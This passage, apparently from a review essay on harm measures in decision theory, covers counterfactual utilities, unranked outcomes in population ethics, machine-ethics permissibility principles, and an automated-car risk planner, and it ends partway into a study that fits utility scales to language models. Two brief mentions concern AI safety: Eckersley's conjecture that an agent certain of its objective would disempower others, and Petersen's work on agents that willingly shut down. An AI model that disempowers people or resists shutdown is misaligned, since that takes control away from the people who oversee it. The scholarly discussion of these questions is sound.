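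But the test is hard to apply. Filipović gives a version in which Maurice isn't worried about cowardice, but if he turned down mountaineering, he would spend the evening watching a documentary about mountains and feel silly. To decide whether this feeling justifies the distinction, we have to know whether it makes staying at home worse in a way that matters, which is what we were trying to find out. Filipović thinks that all such limits either allow too much or lack a justification, and suggests accepting that transitivity is required in some areas of choice and not in others.

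Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, argues that decision theory was never meant to settle this. It assumes that the description of a problem already contains everything the agent cares about, and doesn't assess whether that description is a good one. Koch and colleagues similarly say that statisticians shouldn't tell decision-makers which utilities to adopt or what their preferences should be about.

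That may be reasonable advice for statisticians, but the designer of a program has to choose a description. Without any limit on how actions are described, every program that ranks actions in a cycle could pass a test of transitivity. The context-dependent projection provides one limit by describing each action once, against the same list of alternatives, so plan A can't count as one thing when the program compares it with B and another when it compares it with C. Koch and colleagues' axioms impose some constraint even without this limit, since Gelman and Mikhaeil's repair violates one of them, but they don't prevent cyclic rankings.

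### Utilities that a trial can estimate

A consistent utility function is of little use if nobody can calculate its expected value. The do-no-harm rule has this problem, because its verdict on the guns depends on h. Koch and colleagues therefore pay special attention to additive utilities, which have the form:

u(d; y₁, …, yₙ) = u₁(d, y₁) + … + uₙ(d, yₙ)

Here d is the chosen action and yₖ is what would happen under action k. Each term depends on only one potential outcome. A randomised trial shows how often each outcome follows each action, which is enough to calculate each term's average and add the averages.

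Koch and Imai (2026), in *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss*, prove that no other utilities let trial results determine how much better one action is than another, apart from ones that add a term that is the same for every action. For any other utility, there are two populations that would give the same trial results but differ in that amount.

For example, if half of patients survive with a drug and half survive without it, the drug may make no difference to anyone, or it may save half of them and kill the other half. The do-no-harm rule scores the drug 0 in the first case and 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.5 × 1 = −0.25 in the second. An additive utility must give both cases the same score, so it can't express the do-no-harm rule unless we already know that the drug harms nobody, in which case there is no harm to give extra weight to.

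With only two actions, additive utilities lead to the same choices as standard ones. Suppose an action scores 1 if the patient survives, minus a regret of 0.5 if she would have survived under the other action. If y₁ and y₀ are the survival rates with and without treatment, treatment scores y₁ − 0.5y₀ on average and no treatment scores y₀ − 0.5y₁. The difference is 1.5(y₁ − y₀), so the better action is the one with the higher survival rate. Without the regret term, the difference would be y₁ − y₀, which has the same sign.

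With three actions, regret can change the choice. In an example of Koch and Imai's, a judge can release an arrestee, release him under supervision or detain him until trial. Of all arrestees, 40% would stay out of trouble if released and 45% if supervised, and detention prevents all crime. A crime counts as a loss of 1, supervision as 0.03 and detention as 0.3. Detaining someone adds a regret of r if he would have stayed out of trouble when released, and another r if he would have done so under supervision. Supervising someone who would have stayed out of trouble if released adds a regret of r/10.

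| Decision | Crime and cost | Regret | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Supervise | 0.55 + 0.03 | 0.1r × 0.40 | 0.58 + 0.04r |
| Detain | 0.30 | r × (0.40 + 0.45) | 0.30 + 0.85r |

If regret is left out, the judge should detain. Supervision has the smallest loss if r is between about 0.35 and 0.5, and release does if r is higher.

No standard utility can reproduce this pattern across different populations. If r is 0.4, the loss is 0.596 for supervision and 0.64 for detention. If only 10% of arrestees would stay out of trouble if released, and everything else stays the same, the losses become 0.584 and 0.52, so detention beats supervision. Under a standard utility, the ranking of these two decisions depends only on what each leads to, so a change in the results of release could never reverse it.

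The judge might also want an extra penalty for crimes that a person commits if released but would not have committed under supervision. That penalty isn't additive, because it depends on what the same person would do under both decisions, and no randomised trial could estimate it.

### An application to HIV treatment

*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* keeps a non-additive measure of harm and uses an assumption to make up for the missing information. Its harm rate can compare any two actions, but the learning method compares every action with a fixed reference action. An action's score is its outcome minus β times its harm rate against the reference, where β is a penalty the designer chooses. Each action gets one score in each situation, so the ranking can't contain a cycle.

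To calculate the harm rate, the designer has to assume how strongly a patient's outcomes under different treatments are correlated. The researchers tried several correlations on records of 8,916 synthetic HIV patients, with monthly measurements over five years and four possible drug combinations. A policy that maximised outcomes alone had an average outcome of 6.06 and a harm rate of about 27%. With β at 5, the results were:

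| Assumed correlation | Average outcome | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.11 | 8.1% |
| 0.5 | 5.09 | 10.9% |
| 1 | 5.25 | 11.3% |

In each case the penalty reduced the harm rate by more than half and the average outcome by about 15%. The researchers recommend trying a range of correlations, because the observed data can't show which one is right.

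## Leaving some outcomes unranked

Koch and colleagues' axioms, like most of the measures so far, require a program to rank any two options. A program could instead keep transitivity and leave some pairs unranked, so that the options are neither better or worse than each other nor equally good. *There are no coherence theorems* (Thornley, 2023) explains how this differs from a tie, using a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. If the two were equally good, adding a dollar to the egg would make it the better choice. Someone who still can't choose after the dollar is added has left the two unranked rather than judged them equally good.

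*Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (Eckersley, 2019) argues that AI systems making high-stakes decisions should leave some outcomes unranked. A system with one fixed utility function ranks every outcome, so by theorems like Arrhenius's it must violate some principle that most people find compelling. Eckersley thinks this already matters for software that allocates doctors' time or laboratory tests, because those decisions affect how long people live and whether they have children. He considers it irresponsible for a designer to choose which principle to give up, as defenders of total welfare do, while there is so little agreement about which one should go.

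Training the system on human judgements doesn't remove the problem. People who compare populations two at a time will express the same conflicting principles, and a utility function fitted to their answers has to override some of them. Existing systems usually treat "I can't decide" as a near tie or as no information. Eckersley thinks it sometimes means the person is torn between aims that can't be traded off.

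He also conjectures that a powerful agent that is certain of an open-ended objective will almost always try to disempower others, while one that is uncertain of its objective will usually tolerate them. He doesn't prove this, and it is open to doubt, since power is useful for most of the objectives the uncertain agent might have.

### Two uncertainty theorems

Eckersley's first substitute for a utility function is a partial ordering, which can leave two outcomes unranked. He proves that a partial ordering can escape an impossibility proof that derives a cycle only if it leaves at least two of the comparisons in the cycle unranked. If it left only one unranked, transitivity along the rest of the cycle would rank that pair too.

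In the mere addition paradox, for example, leaving A and B unranked isn't enough, because the other two judgements would still imply that B is better than A. We also have to leave A and A+ unranked, and then the only remaining judgement is that B is better than A+.

The theorem assumes that the partial ordering is transitive, and it gives only a minimum for one cycle. Eckersley treats an unranked pair as "uncertain satisfaction" of a principle rather than a violation. Someone who is sure that A is better than B may reply that a program that doesn't rank A higher is wrong.

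The other substitute is a probability distribution over complete rankings. The program might be 70% sure that one outcome is better than another. Eckersley proves that when *n* principles form a cycle, the program can't get the probability of violating each of them below 1/*n*. Every complete and transitive ranking violates at least one of the principles, so the probabilities of violation must add up to at least 1. With three judgements, the best it can do is this:

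| Ranking, best first | Probability | Judgement it violates |
|---|---|---|
| B, A+, A | 1/3 | A is better than B |
| A, B, A+ | 1/3 | A+ is at least as good as A |
| A+, A, B | 1/3 | B is better than A+ |

Longer cycles need less doubt about each step. A cycle of 20 judgements lets the program be 95% sure of every one.

These probabilities are consistent as beliefs, but they can produce a cycle of choices. Each judgement in the table has a probability of 2/3. A program that compares two populations at a time and follows the more probable verdict will choose A+ over A, B over A+ and A over B. Eckersley suggests instead taking the action most likely to be best if it leads by some margin, and otherwise asking a person. Here each population has a 1/3 chance of being best, so the program asks a person. But if B becomes unavailable, A+ has a 2/3 chance of being best and the program may choose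 it over A, so this rule is menu dependent.

### Critical ranges

In population ethics, the best-known rankings with gaps replace the single critical level with a range of levels. Thornley (2022), in *Critical Levels, Critical Ranges, and Imprecise Exchange Rates in Population Axiology*, gives the formula:

v(X, q) = the sum, over everyone in population X, of (welfare − q)

Population X is at least as good as Y if and only if v(X, q) is at least as high as v(Y, q) for every level q in the range. If neither is at least as good as the other, they are unranked.

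Suppose q ranges from 0 to 20. Adding a person at 10 raises the score by 10 if q is 0 and lowers it by 10 if q is 20, so the populations with and without her are unranked. This fits the common belief that creating a moderately happy person is neither good nor bad in itself. Broome (2005) points out in *Should We Value Population?* that "neither good nor bad" can't mean "equally good" here. If adding her at 10 and adding her at 15 were both exactly as good as not adding her, they would be as good as each other, but she is better off at 15.

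The range also blocks the one-round version of the mere addition paradox:

| Population | Score if q is 0 | Score if q is 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 at 100 | 1,000 | 800 |
| 10 at 101 and 1,000 at 1 | 2,010 | −18,190 |
| 1,010 at 2 | 2,020 | −18,180 |

The third population is better than the second, and the first is unranked against both, which leaves exactly the two unranked pairs that Eckersley's theorem requires. The crowd at 2 is therefore neither better nor worse than the ten excellent lives. The range also softens the sadistic conclusion, because adding one person at −50 is now unranked against adding ten people at 10. However, a program still can't rank adding the ten good lives as better.

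Some problems of a fixed critical level remain at the top of the range. Enough lives at 21 still outrank ten excellent ones. No number of people at 19.99 is better than one person at 20.01, because only the life at 20.01 has a positive score when q is 20.

### New lives that cancel injuries

Broome's main objection is that unranked additions can cancel real harms. Suppose an option creates a person at 10 and also injures an existing person, who loses 5. The change in the score now lies between −15 and +5, so the option is still unranked against doing nothing. Intuitively, a bad change and a neutral change should add up to a bad change. Broome calls this kind of neutrality "greedy" because it swallows good and bad effects alike.

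Adding enough people can cancel almost any advantage one population has over another. A population of 1,000 people at 100 is better than one of 1,000 people in agony at −100. But if we add 20,001 people at 10 to the happy population, its score at a q of 20 falls to −120,010, just below the other's −120,000. The happy population is then no longer better than the one in agony, although everyone in it has a good life.

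Broome applies this to global warming, which he expects to kill tens of millions of people. It will also change how many people are ever born, probably by much more than the number killed. If a wide range of lives is neutral, we would probably have to conclude that global warming isn't bad overall. Broome finds this absurd and concludes that there is at most one neutral level.

Rabinowicz (2009), in *Broome and the Intuition of Neutrality*, replies that a "neutral" change could be one that leaves the value of the world exactly as it was, or one that makes the world neither better nor worse. Only the first kind should have no effect on the balance of other gains and losses, and defenders of the range claim only the second. Rabinowicz adds that Broome's own theory, on which there is a single neutral level but no fact about exactly where it lies, has the same difficulty. Suppose Adam and Eve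 could live alone at wellbeing levels of 30 and 40, or live with 100 other people, with everyone at level 3. If the neutral level is 1, the crowded world is better by 204 to 68. If it is 3, the couple's world is better by 64 to 0.

This reply shows that the range is coherent, but not that it is a good measure of harm. A program using it could injure people and treat the result as no worse, as long as the same plan created enough new lives. It wouldn't injure people gratuitously, since creating the new person without the injury is better at every level in the range. The danger comes from plans that can't create the new lives without the injuries, such as a housing policy that lets the population grow but makes current residents ill.

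Thornley instead locates the gaps within each life. His Imprecise Exchange Rates View measures happiness and suffering separately and allows several ways of weighing them. Suppose the weight on happiness can be anything from 0.4 to 0.6, with the rest on suffering. A life with 50 units of happiness and 40 of suffering then scores between −4 and +14, so adding it is neither better nor worse. A life with some happiness and no suffering always has a positive score, so adding such lives can't stop a happy population from being better than one in agony, although adding enough mixed lives still can.

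This view can also leave two populations of the same size unranked, which a critical range can't do because q cancels out when the sizes are equal. The difference matters for ordinary decisions, such as whether a painful treatment is worth it for one patient.

### Trading down through an unranked option

Gaps also create a problem over time. Suppose a program with the range of 0 to 20 is revising a plan:

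| Plan | Ann | Ben | Score if q is 0 | Score if q is 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | not created | 50 | 30 |
| 2 | 50 | 10 | 60 | 20 |
| 3 | 45 | not created | 45 | 25 |

Plan 2 is unranked against both of the others, so the program may replace Plan 1 with Plan 2, and later replace Plan 2 with Plan 3. But Plan 3 is Plan 1 with Ann worse off. The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested a money pump with this structure. Gustafsson discusses it in *Money-Pump Arguments*, where he defends every axiom of expected utility theory, including completeness.

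This money pump is weaker than the one against cycles, because nothing forces the program to make either swap. Thornley therefore proposes in *There are no coherence theorems* that the program should never choose an option worse than one it has already turned down. A program that gave up Plan 1 for Plan 2 would then refuse Plan 3.

He argues that the rule never makes an agent act against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows what offers are coming, and it can predict its own later choices. Suppose it can take A now or move on to a choice between B and C. The rule could make the agent act against its preferences only if it ruled out B for being worse than A while the agent preferred B to C. But then, by transitivity, C would also be worse than A, so the agent would have foreseen that moving on led to something worse and taken A.

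An agent that doesn't know which options it will face later may be left with only options that are worse than one it gave up. Thornley would attribute that loss to the agent's ignorance rather than its preferences.

A different objection is that the rule removes the gaps in practice. After giving up Plan 1, the program behaves as if it preferred Plan 2 to Plan 3. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen, 2023) studies a formal version of the rule and proves that an agent using it never follows a plan that is worse than another available one, even under uncertainty. A comment on the paper objects that such an agent merely picks a plan at the start and then acts as though its preferences were complete. Petersen replies that the test is which plans were permissible at the start. A mule that can't compare hay with water may walk to either. Once it sets off, we can predict where it will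 end up, but that doesn't show that it preferred one all along. Some gaps can close if options appear that the agent had never considered, but Petersen proves a limit on how many.

That may be enough for Petersen's purpose, which is to help design an agent that willingly shuts down. It is less reassuring for Eckersley's purpose, because the program settles a moral question arbitrarily and then keeps that answer. Two programs with the same values and remaining options could also treat Ann differently because they had rejected different options earlier.

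The rule doesn't stop greedy neutrality either. Suppose Ann starts alone at 50, and each new plan takes 5 from her and adds one person at 10. Every plan is unranked against all the earlier ones, so the program never chooses a plan worse than one it has turned down, yet after 20 swaps Ann is at −50. Thornley describes the same kind of slide in his 2022 paper.

Unranked outcomes also cause trouble when choices involve risk. Suppose a program can create one person at 10, or flip a coin and create either nobody or two people at 11. The coin flip has an expected score of 11 − q, against 10 − q for the single person, so it is better at every level in the range. Yet neither possible result of the flip is better than creating the person at 10. This violates the principle that one gamble is better than another only if some possible result of the first is better than some possible result of the second.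 Lederman (2023) calls this principle Negative Dominance and proves, in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, that it conflicts with independence once preferences have gaps and there are enough options to compare.

### Choosing when no option is best

A program that leaves some outcomes unranked still has to select an action. It can't treat unranked options as equally good, because Plan 1 would then be as good as Plan 2, and Plan 2 as good as Plan 3, although Plan 1 is better than Plan 3.

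The simplest rule is to choose any undominated option, meaning one that no other available option beats. If the program compares all three plans at once, it rules out Plan 3 and may choose either of the others. The designer still has to specify how it picks between them, or the choice will depend on something irrelevant, such as the order of the plans in memory.

Drawing lots is still arbitrary, but Eckersley notes that random choice among well-supported actions won't systematically favour one objective over another. The program should draw once among complete plans, or keep a record of the plans it has rejected. If it draws between Plans 1 and 2, and then between Plans 2 and 3 whenever Plan 2 wins, it will end up with Plan 3 a quarter of the time.

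The program could also defer to a person. *Asymmetric Dominance, Deferral and Status Quo Bias in a Theory of Choice* (Gerasimou, 2012) models people who choose an option only if nothing available is better and it is better than something else available. A program built this way would defer if only Plans 1 and 2 were available. If Plan 3 were added, it would choose Plan 1, because Plan 1, unlike Plan 2, is better than Plan 3. As with minimax regret, the choice between two plans would depend on whether a third plan that nobody should choose was available.

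The person may also be unable to rank the outcomes, and Eckersley warns that people often don't question a decision tool's output enough. Deferring also takes time. Bob couldn't have reacted quickly enough to a warning, so a car that left the choice of injury to him would hit the stationary car before he could choose.

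## Harm scores in machine-ethics programs and automated cars

A car that has no time to consult anyone needs a rule that always selects an action. Some machine-ethics programs classify plans as permissible or impermissible by the harms that remain at the end. Software for automated cars more often scores each manoeuvre and picks the one with the lowest score.

### Sorting plans by the harms they leave

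Limarga, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Formalisation and Evaluation of Properties for Consequentialist Machine Ethics*, express five ethical principles in a logical language for describing actions and their effects. Each principle takes a set of plans and picks out the permissible ones:

- **Utilitarianism** permits the plans whose final state has the most "goodness", a number that the designer supplies.
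- **Hedonism** permits any plan whose final state has more goodness than the starting state.
- **No New Harm** forbids plans that lead to a harm that was absent at the start.
- **Remove Harm** forbids plans that leave a harm from the start in place.
- **Harm Avoidance** forbids both.

The three harm principles ignore any harm that every available plan would lead to. They also treat harm as a yes-or-no matter, without degrees.

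Limarga and colleagues check the principles against 15 properties. Eight come from ethics and seven from social choice theory, which studies how groups can choose consistently.

| Property | What it requires | Principles that fail it |
|---|---|---|
| Consequential equivalence | Plans with the same final state get the same verdict | None |
| Maximal welfare | No available plan has more goodness than a permissible one | All but Utilitarianism |
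| Aggregationism | Any plan with at least as much goodness as a permissible one is permissible | The three harm principles |
| Independence | A permissible plan stays permissible whatever the alternatives | All but Hedonism |
| Beneficence | A permissible plan improves on the starting state | All but Hedonism |
| Positive responsibility | Plans that bring about the same new facts get the same verdict | All but No New Harm |
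| Negative responsibility | Plans that preserve the same old facts get the same verdict | All but Remove Harm |
| Harmlessness | If a plan is permissible, so is any plan that leaves no harms beyond those it leaves | Utilitarianism, Hedonism |
| Consistency preservation | At least one available plan is permissible | All but Utilitarianism |
| Iteration | Applying the principle again to the permissible plans changes nothing | None |
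| Cut | Removing only impermissible plans leaves the permissible ones permissible | None |
| Aizerman | Removing only impermissible plans doesn't make another one permissible | The three harm principles |
| Chernoff | Removing any plans leaves the remaining permissible ones permissible | None |
| Sen | If two sets share a plan that is permissible in both, any plan permissible in their overlap is permissible in both | None |
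| Arrow | If a permissible plan remains after a removal, no verdict on the remaining plans changes | None |

In one example, a robot is in an office building with a fire on the top floor. It can extinguish the fire, evacuate the employees or call the fire department. It can do one or more of these in any order, which gives it 15 options. The employees get hurt unless the robot evacuates them first, and the building suffers more damage unless the robot extinguishes the fire first.

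Nobody is hurt at the start, so No New Harm permits only the five plans that begin with evacuation. The fire is already burning, so Remove Harm permits only the five that begin with extinguishing it. No plan begins with both, so Harm Avoidance permits none of them.

If the robot has no extinguisher, every remaining plan leaves the building damaged, so that harm no longer counts, and Harm Avoidance permits the two plans that begin with evacuation. The principle fails Aizerman here because these plans become permissible only when an option is removed. This can happen only when no plan was permissible to begin with, because otherwise the Arrow property would keep the verdicts fixed.

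Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel (2019), in *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, define the same rule and call it the Asimovian principle, after Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics. They apply it to a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it towards one other person. Each course leads to a death that the other would avoid, so the rule permits neither. Comparing the number of deaths would favour diverting the trolley, but the rule only checks whether a course causes avoidable harm, not how much.

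Limarga and colleagues also try numerical scores for goodness in the fire example. If goodness is the number of uninjured employees, Utilitarianism permits the plans that begin with evacuation. Hedonism permits no plan, because everyone was uninjured at the start and no plan can improve on that. Including the building in the score requires an exchange rate between injuries and damage. With the values they chose, evacuating and then extinguishing the fire scores the same as extinguishing it and then evacuating. They can avoid the exchange rate by ranking plans by safety and using damage only to break ties. That ranking is consistent, but it lets the smallest difference in injuries outweigh any amount of damage.

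### How an automated car scores a manoeuvre

*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) presents a planner that does use exchange rates. At each time step, it generates many possible paths for the car, estimates the risk that each path poses to every road user, and follows the path with the lowest score.

Risk is the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do. A neural network predicts where each road user is likely to go, with a spread around the most likely path. The planner uses this prediction to calculate the probability that the automated car's shape will overlap another vehicle's.

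The harm to a person is a number from 0 to 1. It depends mainly on how abruptly the collision changes the speed of that person's vehicle. For vehicles A and B with masses m and speeds v, meeting at an angle α, the change for A is:

Δv_A = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 v_A v_B cos α)

If a 1,500 kg car and a 13,500 kg truck collide head-on, each at 10 metres per second, the car's speed changes by 18 metres per second and the truck's by only 2. The planner converts this change into harm with:

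H = 1 / (1 + exp(c₀ − c₁Δv − c_area))

Here c_area depends on which part of the vehicle is hit. Geisslinger and colleagues fitted the coefficients to American crash records, separately for people in vehicles and for pedestrians and cyclists. H is the probability of at least a serious injury, so a broken thigh and a death count the same. They explain that they didn't want to decide in general whether death is worse than a life-long injury.

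A road user's risk changes along the path, and the planner uses the highest value it reaches. It combines these risks into one cost:

risk cost = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M − w_B J_R

- **J_B** is the average risk across all road users. Minimising it minimises total risk.
- **J_E** is the average difference in risk between two road users, which measures inequality.
- **J_M** is the greatest harm that anyone could suffer, however unlikely, raised to a power γ of at least 1. It gives priority to whoever would be worst off.
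- **J_R** reduces the weight on people who are responsible for the danger, for example by breaking traffic rules. It adds up each person's risk multiplied by a responsibility r between 0 and 1.

The weights w set how much each principle counts. The planner also has a maximum acceptable risk, and it chooses a path that exceeds this limit only if every path does. To rank acceptable paths, it adds costs for discomfort and slow progress to the risk cost. If no path is acceptable, it ranks them by risk alone.

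As printed, the formula divides J_B by the number of road users but doesn't do the same for the responsibility term, J_R. With four road users, someone with a responsibility of 0.5 gets a weight of 1/4 in J_B, and J_R subtracts 1/2 from that weight. Together, the two terms would reward the car for putting that person in more danger, which Geisslinger and colleagues say the formula never does. Dividing J_R by the number of road users as well would correct this.

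### Three principles that choose three manoeuvres

*An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, 2024) gives the example of a car driving between a truck on its left and a cyclist on its right. Moving left increases the risk to the car's own passenger, and moving right increases the risk to the cyclist.

Suppose that hitting the truck would do 0.2 units of harm to the passenger and none to the truck driver, and that hitting the cyclist would do 0.5 to the cyclist alone. The chance of hitting the truck is 2.5% on the left and 1% in the middle. The chance of hitting the cyclist is 0.4% in the middle and 0.6% on the right. With risks in thousandths, this gives:

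| Position | Passenger's risk | Truck driver's risk | Cyclist's risk | Average risk | Average difference | Greatest harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1.67 | 3.33 | 0.2 |
| Middle | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 0.5 |
| Right | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 0.5 |

Minimising total risk favours the right, equality favours the middle, and priority for the worst-off favours the left. Kirchmair and Paulo (2023), in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*, object that the planner takes some principles out of context and that its principles can directly oppose each other in some scenarios.

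The weights settle such conflicts, but even when they are equal, one term can dominate the cost. If all three weights are 1 and γ is 1, the greatest harm contributes at least 0.2 to the cost, while the other two terms together never exceed 0.005, so the car moves left. If γ is 10, the greatest harm contributes only about 0.001 for the middle and the right and almost 0 for the left, and the car stays in the middle. If we then lower the weight on equality to 0.4, the car moves right. Geisslinger and colleagues leave the final weights to a future social consensus and suggest that countries or even individuals might want different ones.

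### Comparing people is safe, comparing options is not

The planner's ranking is complete and transitive even though the principles conflict. The equality term compares people only within a single manoeuvre, so each manoeuvre's score doesn't depend on the alternatives. The ranking remains complete and transitive with the limit on risk, because the limit only places acceptable manoeuvres above the others.

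A term that compared each person's risk across manoeuvres would be different. Suppose the car penalises the largest extra risk that a manoeuvre gives any one person compared with the alternative. Ann, Bo and Cy would be equally badly hurt in a collision and face these risks, in thousandths:

| Manoeuvre | Ann | Bo | Cy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Cy's risk is 2 higher under A than under B, while Ann's and Bo's are each only 1 higher under B than under A, so B beats A. For the same reason, C beats B and A beats C. Adding the planner's existing terms wouldn't break this cycle, whatever their weights, because the average risk, the inequality and the greatest harm are the same for all three manoeuvres. If the car instead compares each person's risk with the lowest she could have had under any available manoeuvre, the three manoeuvres tie. But if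 C becomes unavailable, B beats A, so this measure is menu dependent.

The planner has a different weakness, which it shares with average welfare and with the group penalty of Beckers and colleagues. Its choice can depend on people whom nothing it does will affect. Geisslinger and colleagues divide by the number of road users so that the same weights suit quiet and busy roads. Extra bystanders therefore reduce the average risk and the average difference, but not the greatest harm. With equal weights and γ at 10, the costs in thousandths are:

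| Road users | Left | Middle | Right | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original 3 | 5.00 | 3.64 | 3.98 | Middle |
| 1 bystander added | 3.75 | 3.31 | 3.23 | Right |
| 4 bystanders added | 2.14 | 2.50 | 2.26 | Left |

The bystanders face no risk in any of these cases. But the car replans at every step, so it could move towards the cyclist when its sensors detect one person on the pavement and towards the truck when they detect three more.

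Also, a stricter limit on risk doesn't always protect the person in most danger. Suppose there are four bystanders, the limit applies to each person, and the positions are equally comfortable and quick. If the limit is 6 thousandths, the car moves left. At 4, the left is unacceptable and the car moves right. At 2.5, only the middle is acceptable. But at 1.5, no position is acceptable, so the planner considers all three again and the car moves left, which gives one person the highest risk in the table.

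### Whose injuries may the car compare?

All of these terms assume that a harm of 0.5 means the same for a cyclist as for a passenger. To achieve this, the planner bases everyone's harm score on the same kind of injury, but some people are hurt more easily than others. An impact that bruises a 20-year-old pedestrian may break the hip of an 80-year-old.

Designers in Germany have to consider *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), a report containing 20 rules from a commission appointed by the country's transport minister. According to a summary by iMOVE, an Australian transport research centre, one rule prohibits "any distinction between individuals based on personal features" when an accident is unavoidable, and lists these features as age, gender and physical or mental constitution. Geisslinger and colleagues accordingly leave age, gender and quality of life out of their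 harm model. They do distinguish between people inside and outside vehicles, since this depends on how someone is travelling rather than on a personal feature.

Following the rule can increase the number of injuries. Suppose the same impact would seriously injure a younger pedestrian with a probability of 0.3 and an older one with a probability of 0.6, and a model that ignores age uses 0.45 for both. The car must choose between a 1.2% chance of hitting the younger person and a 1% chance of hitting the older one. Per 1,000 such choices, the model predicts 5.4 serious injuries for the first option and 4.5 for the second, so the car chooses the second. The actual expected numbers are 3.6 and 6, so the car causes 2.4 more serious injuries on average than it would with a model that included age.

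But a car using the more accurate model would regularly direct danger towards young people because they are young, which is the kind of distinction the rule forbids. Both models give every manoeuvre one fixed score, so consistency doesn't help us choose between them.

### Tests in simulation

Geisslinger and colleagues tested their planner in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios. Some were recordings of real traffic, and the researchers had designed others to be dangerous. They compared it with a selfish planner, which minimised only the car's own risk, and a standard planner, which ignored risk. They left out the responsibility principle, because the simulated road users followed fixed paths and didn't react to the car, and gave the other principles equal weights.

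Most risks were close to zero under every planner, so the researchers looked at the 100 highest for each group of road users. The ethical planner put the car at about as much risk as the selfish one did, but put other people, especially pedestrians and cyclists, at much less. In the accidents that actually occurred, however, the two planners did similar amounts of harm to pedestrians and cyclists. The researchers attribute this partly to errors in the risk model and partly to the small number of accidents. In February 2023, their university in Munich reported that the planner had been validated only in simulations and that tests on a research vehicle would follow (TUM 2023).

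More recent work has examined how to choose the weights. Geisslinger's dissertation takes them from an experiment on people's preferences. Krügel and Uhl (2025), in *The global consensus on the risk management of autonomous driving*, surveyed almost 11,000 people in eight countries and found strikingly similar preferences across cultures, so there is less reason to expect each country to need its own weights. The vast majority of respondents also did not simply minimise the probability of accidents, so a planner that did only that would not match what people want.

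In *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) argue that the Munich planner estimates risk only from the car's point of view. A car overtaking through another driver's blind spot may know its manoeuvre is safe, but the other driver can't predict it. Tolksdorf and colleagues also say the planner ignores differences in how badly a collision would hurt each side. The second criticism seems mistaken, since the harm formula gives very different results for the car and the truck.

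Their own planner can minimise the car's risk, the risk to others as those others would see it, or the average of the two. They ran it in 683 scenarios, of which 547 were at T-junctions, 71 involved merging and 65 came from recordings of an American highway. They ran each scenario seven times. One run minimised only the car's risk, and the other six covered the other two aims at three levels of uncertainty about what the car would do next.

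Compared with minimising only the car's own risk, minimising the average risk raised the car's risk by 7.5% to 8.7% and lowered the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4% to 22.3%. Minimising only the risk to others gave the worst overall results, because it put the car in much more danger without consistently making other people much safer than minimising the average did. As in the Munich tests, the other road users didn't react to the car, so the simulations can't show whether people would take advantage of a car programmed to take more risk for their benefit.

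### The cost of evaluating plans

A score is useful only if the program can compute it in time. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (Stenseke, 2023) considers an agent that can look up the value of any plan instantly but has to find the best one. If actions can affect each other's results, the agent must check every combination. Four possible actions give 15 combinations, or 64 plans if the order matters. Ten actions give 1,023 combinations, or almost ten million ordered plans.

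Real programs must also predict what each plan will lead to. A common tool is a Bayesian network, a diagram of which events depend on which, with a probability for each link. Stenseke notes that calculating exact probabilities in an arbitrary network is NP-hard, and so is approximating them. This means that no known method for either task is fast in every case. The calculations are much easier in networks with simple structures, such as a single chain of causes, but these may leave out a cause that matters.

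Judging a plan that someone else has already made can be just as difficult. Lindner and colleagues analyse how hard it is under several principles:

| Principle | What the program has to check | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Deontology | No action in the plan is bad in itself | Polynomial time |
| Do no harm | Skipping some of the actions would not have avoided any of the harm | co-NP-complete |
| Utilitarianism | No reachable outcome has higher utility | PSPACE-complete |
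| Asimovian principle | No other plan avoids any of the harm | PSPACE-complete |

Checking a plan against deontology takes little computation because the program only reads a label on each action and ignores the consequences. Under the do-no-harm principle, the program might have to test the effect of skipping every subset of the plan's actions, and a plan with 30 actions has more than a billion subsets. A proposed answer is quick to check but can be slow to find, as with the causal definition of harm by Beckers and colleagues.

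To confirm that a plan is best, or that its harm was unavoidable, the program has to rule out every other plan it could have made, including very long ones. This is as hard as planning itself. Limarga and colleagues avoid this difficulty only because they apply their principles to a given list of plans.

The Munich planner also works from a list of paths, which it generates by sampling. In IoT World Today's *Ethical Algorithm Developed for Self-Driving Vehicles*, Geisslinger says it chooses among thousands of possible behaviours in a fraction of a second. It finds the best path on its list, which may not be the best one available. Since each path has a fixed place in the planner's ranking, generating more paths never leads it to choose a lower-ranked one. Under Harm Avoidance, however, a longer list can leave the program with no permissible plan, because each new plan may show that a harm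 was avoidable.

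## Fitting one utility scale to language models' choices

The Munich planner ranks paths consistently because its designers gave it a formula for harm. A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, has no such formula. But researchers can ask it to choose between many pairs of outcomes and check whether one utility scale fits its answers. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tried this with 23 models in *Utility Engineering*.

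### From pairs of answers to a scale

The researchers wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty. They showed a model two of them, labelled A and B, and asked which "implied state of the world" it would prefer, with only the letter as an answer. A model's answers can vary between runs, so they asked each question 20 times, 10 in each order. If the model picked the kayak 14 times, they recorded a 70% preference for it.

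The 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs. The researchers asked about 8,965 of them, concentrating on pairs whose ranking was still in doubt. They then fitted a Thurstonian model, which treats the utility of each outcome as a random draw from a bell curve. If outcome x has mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x), the predicted chance of choosing x over y is:

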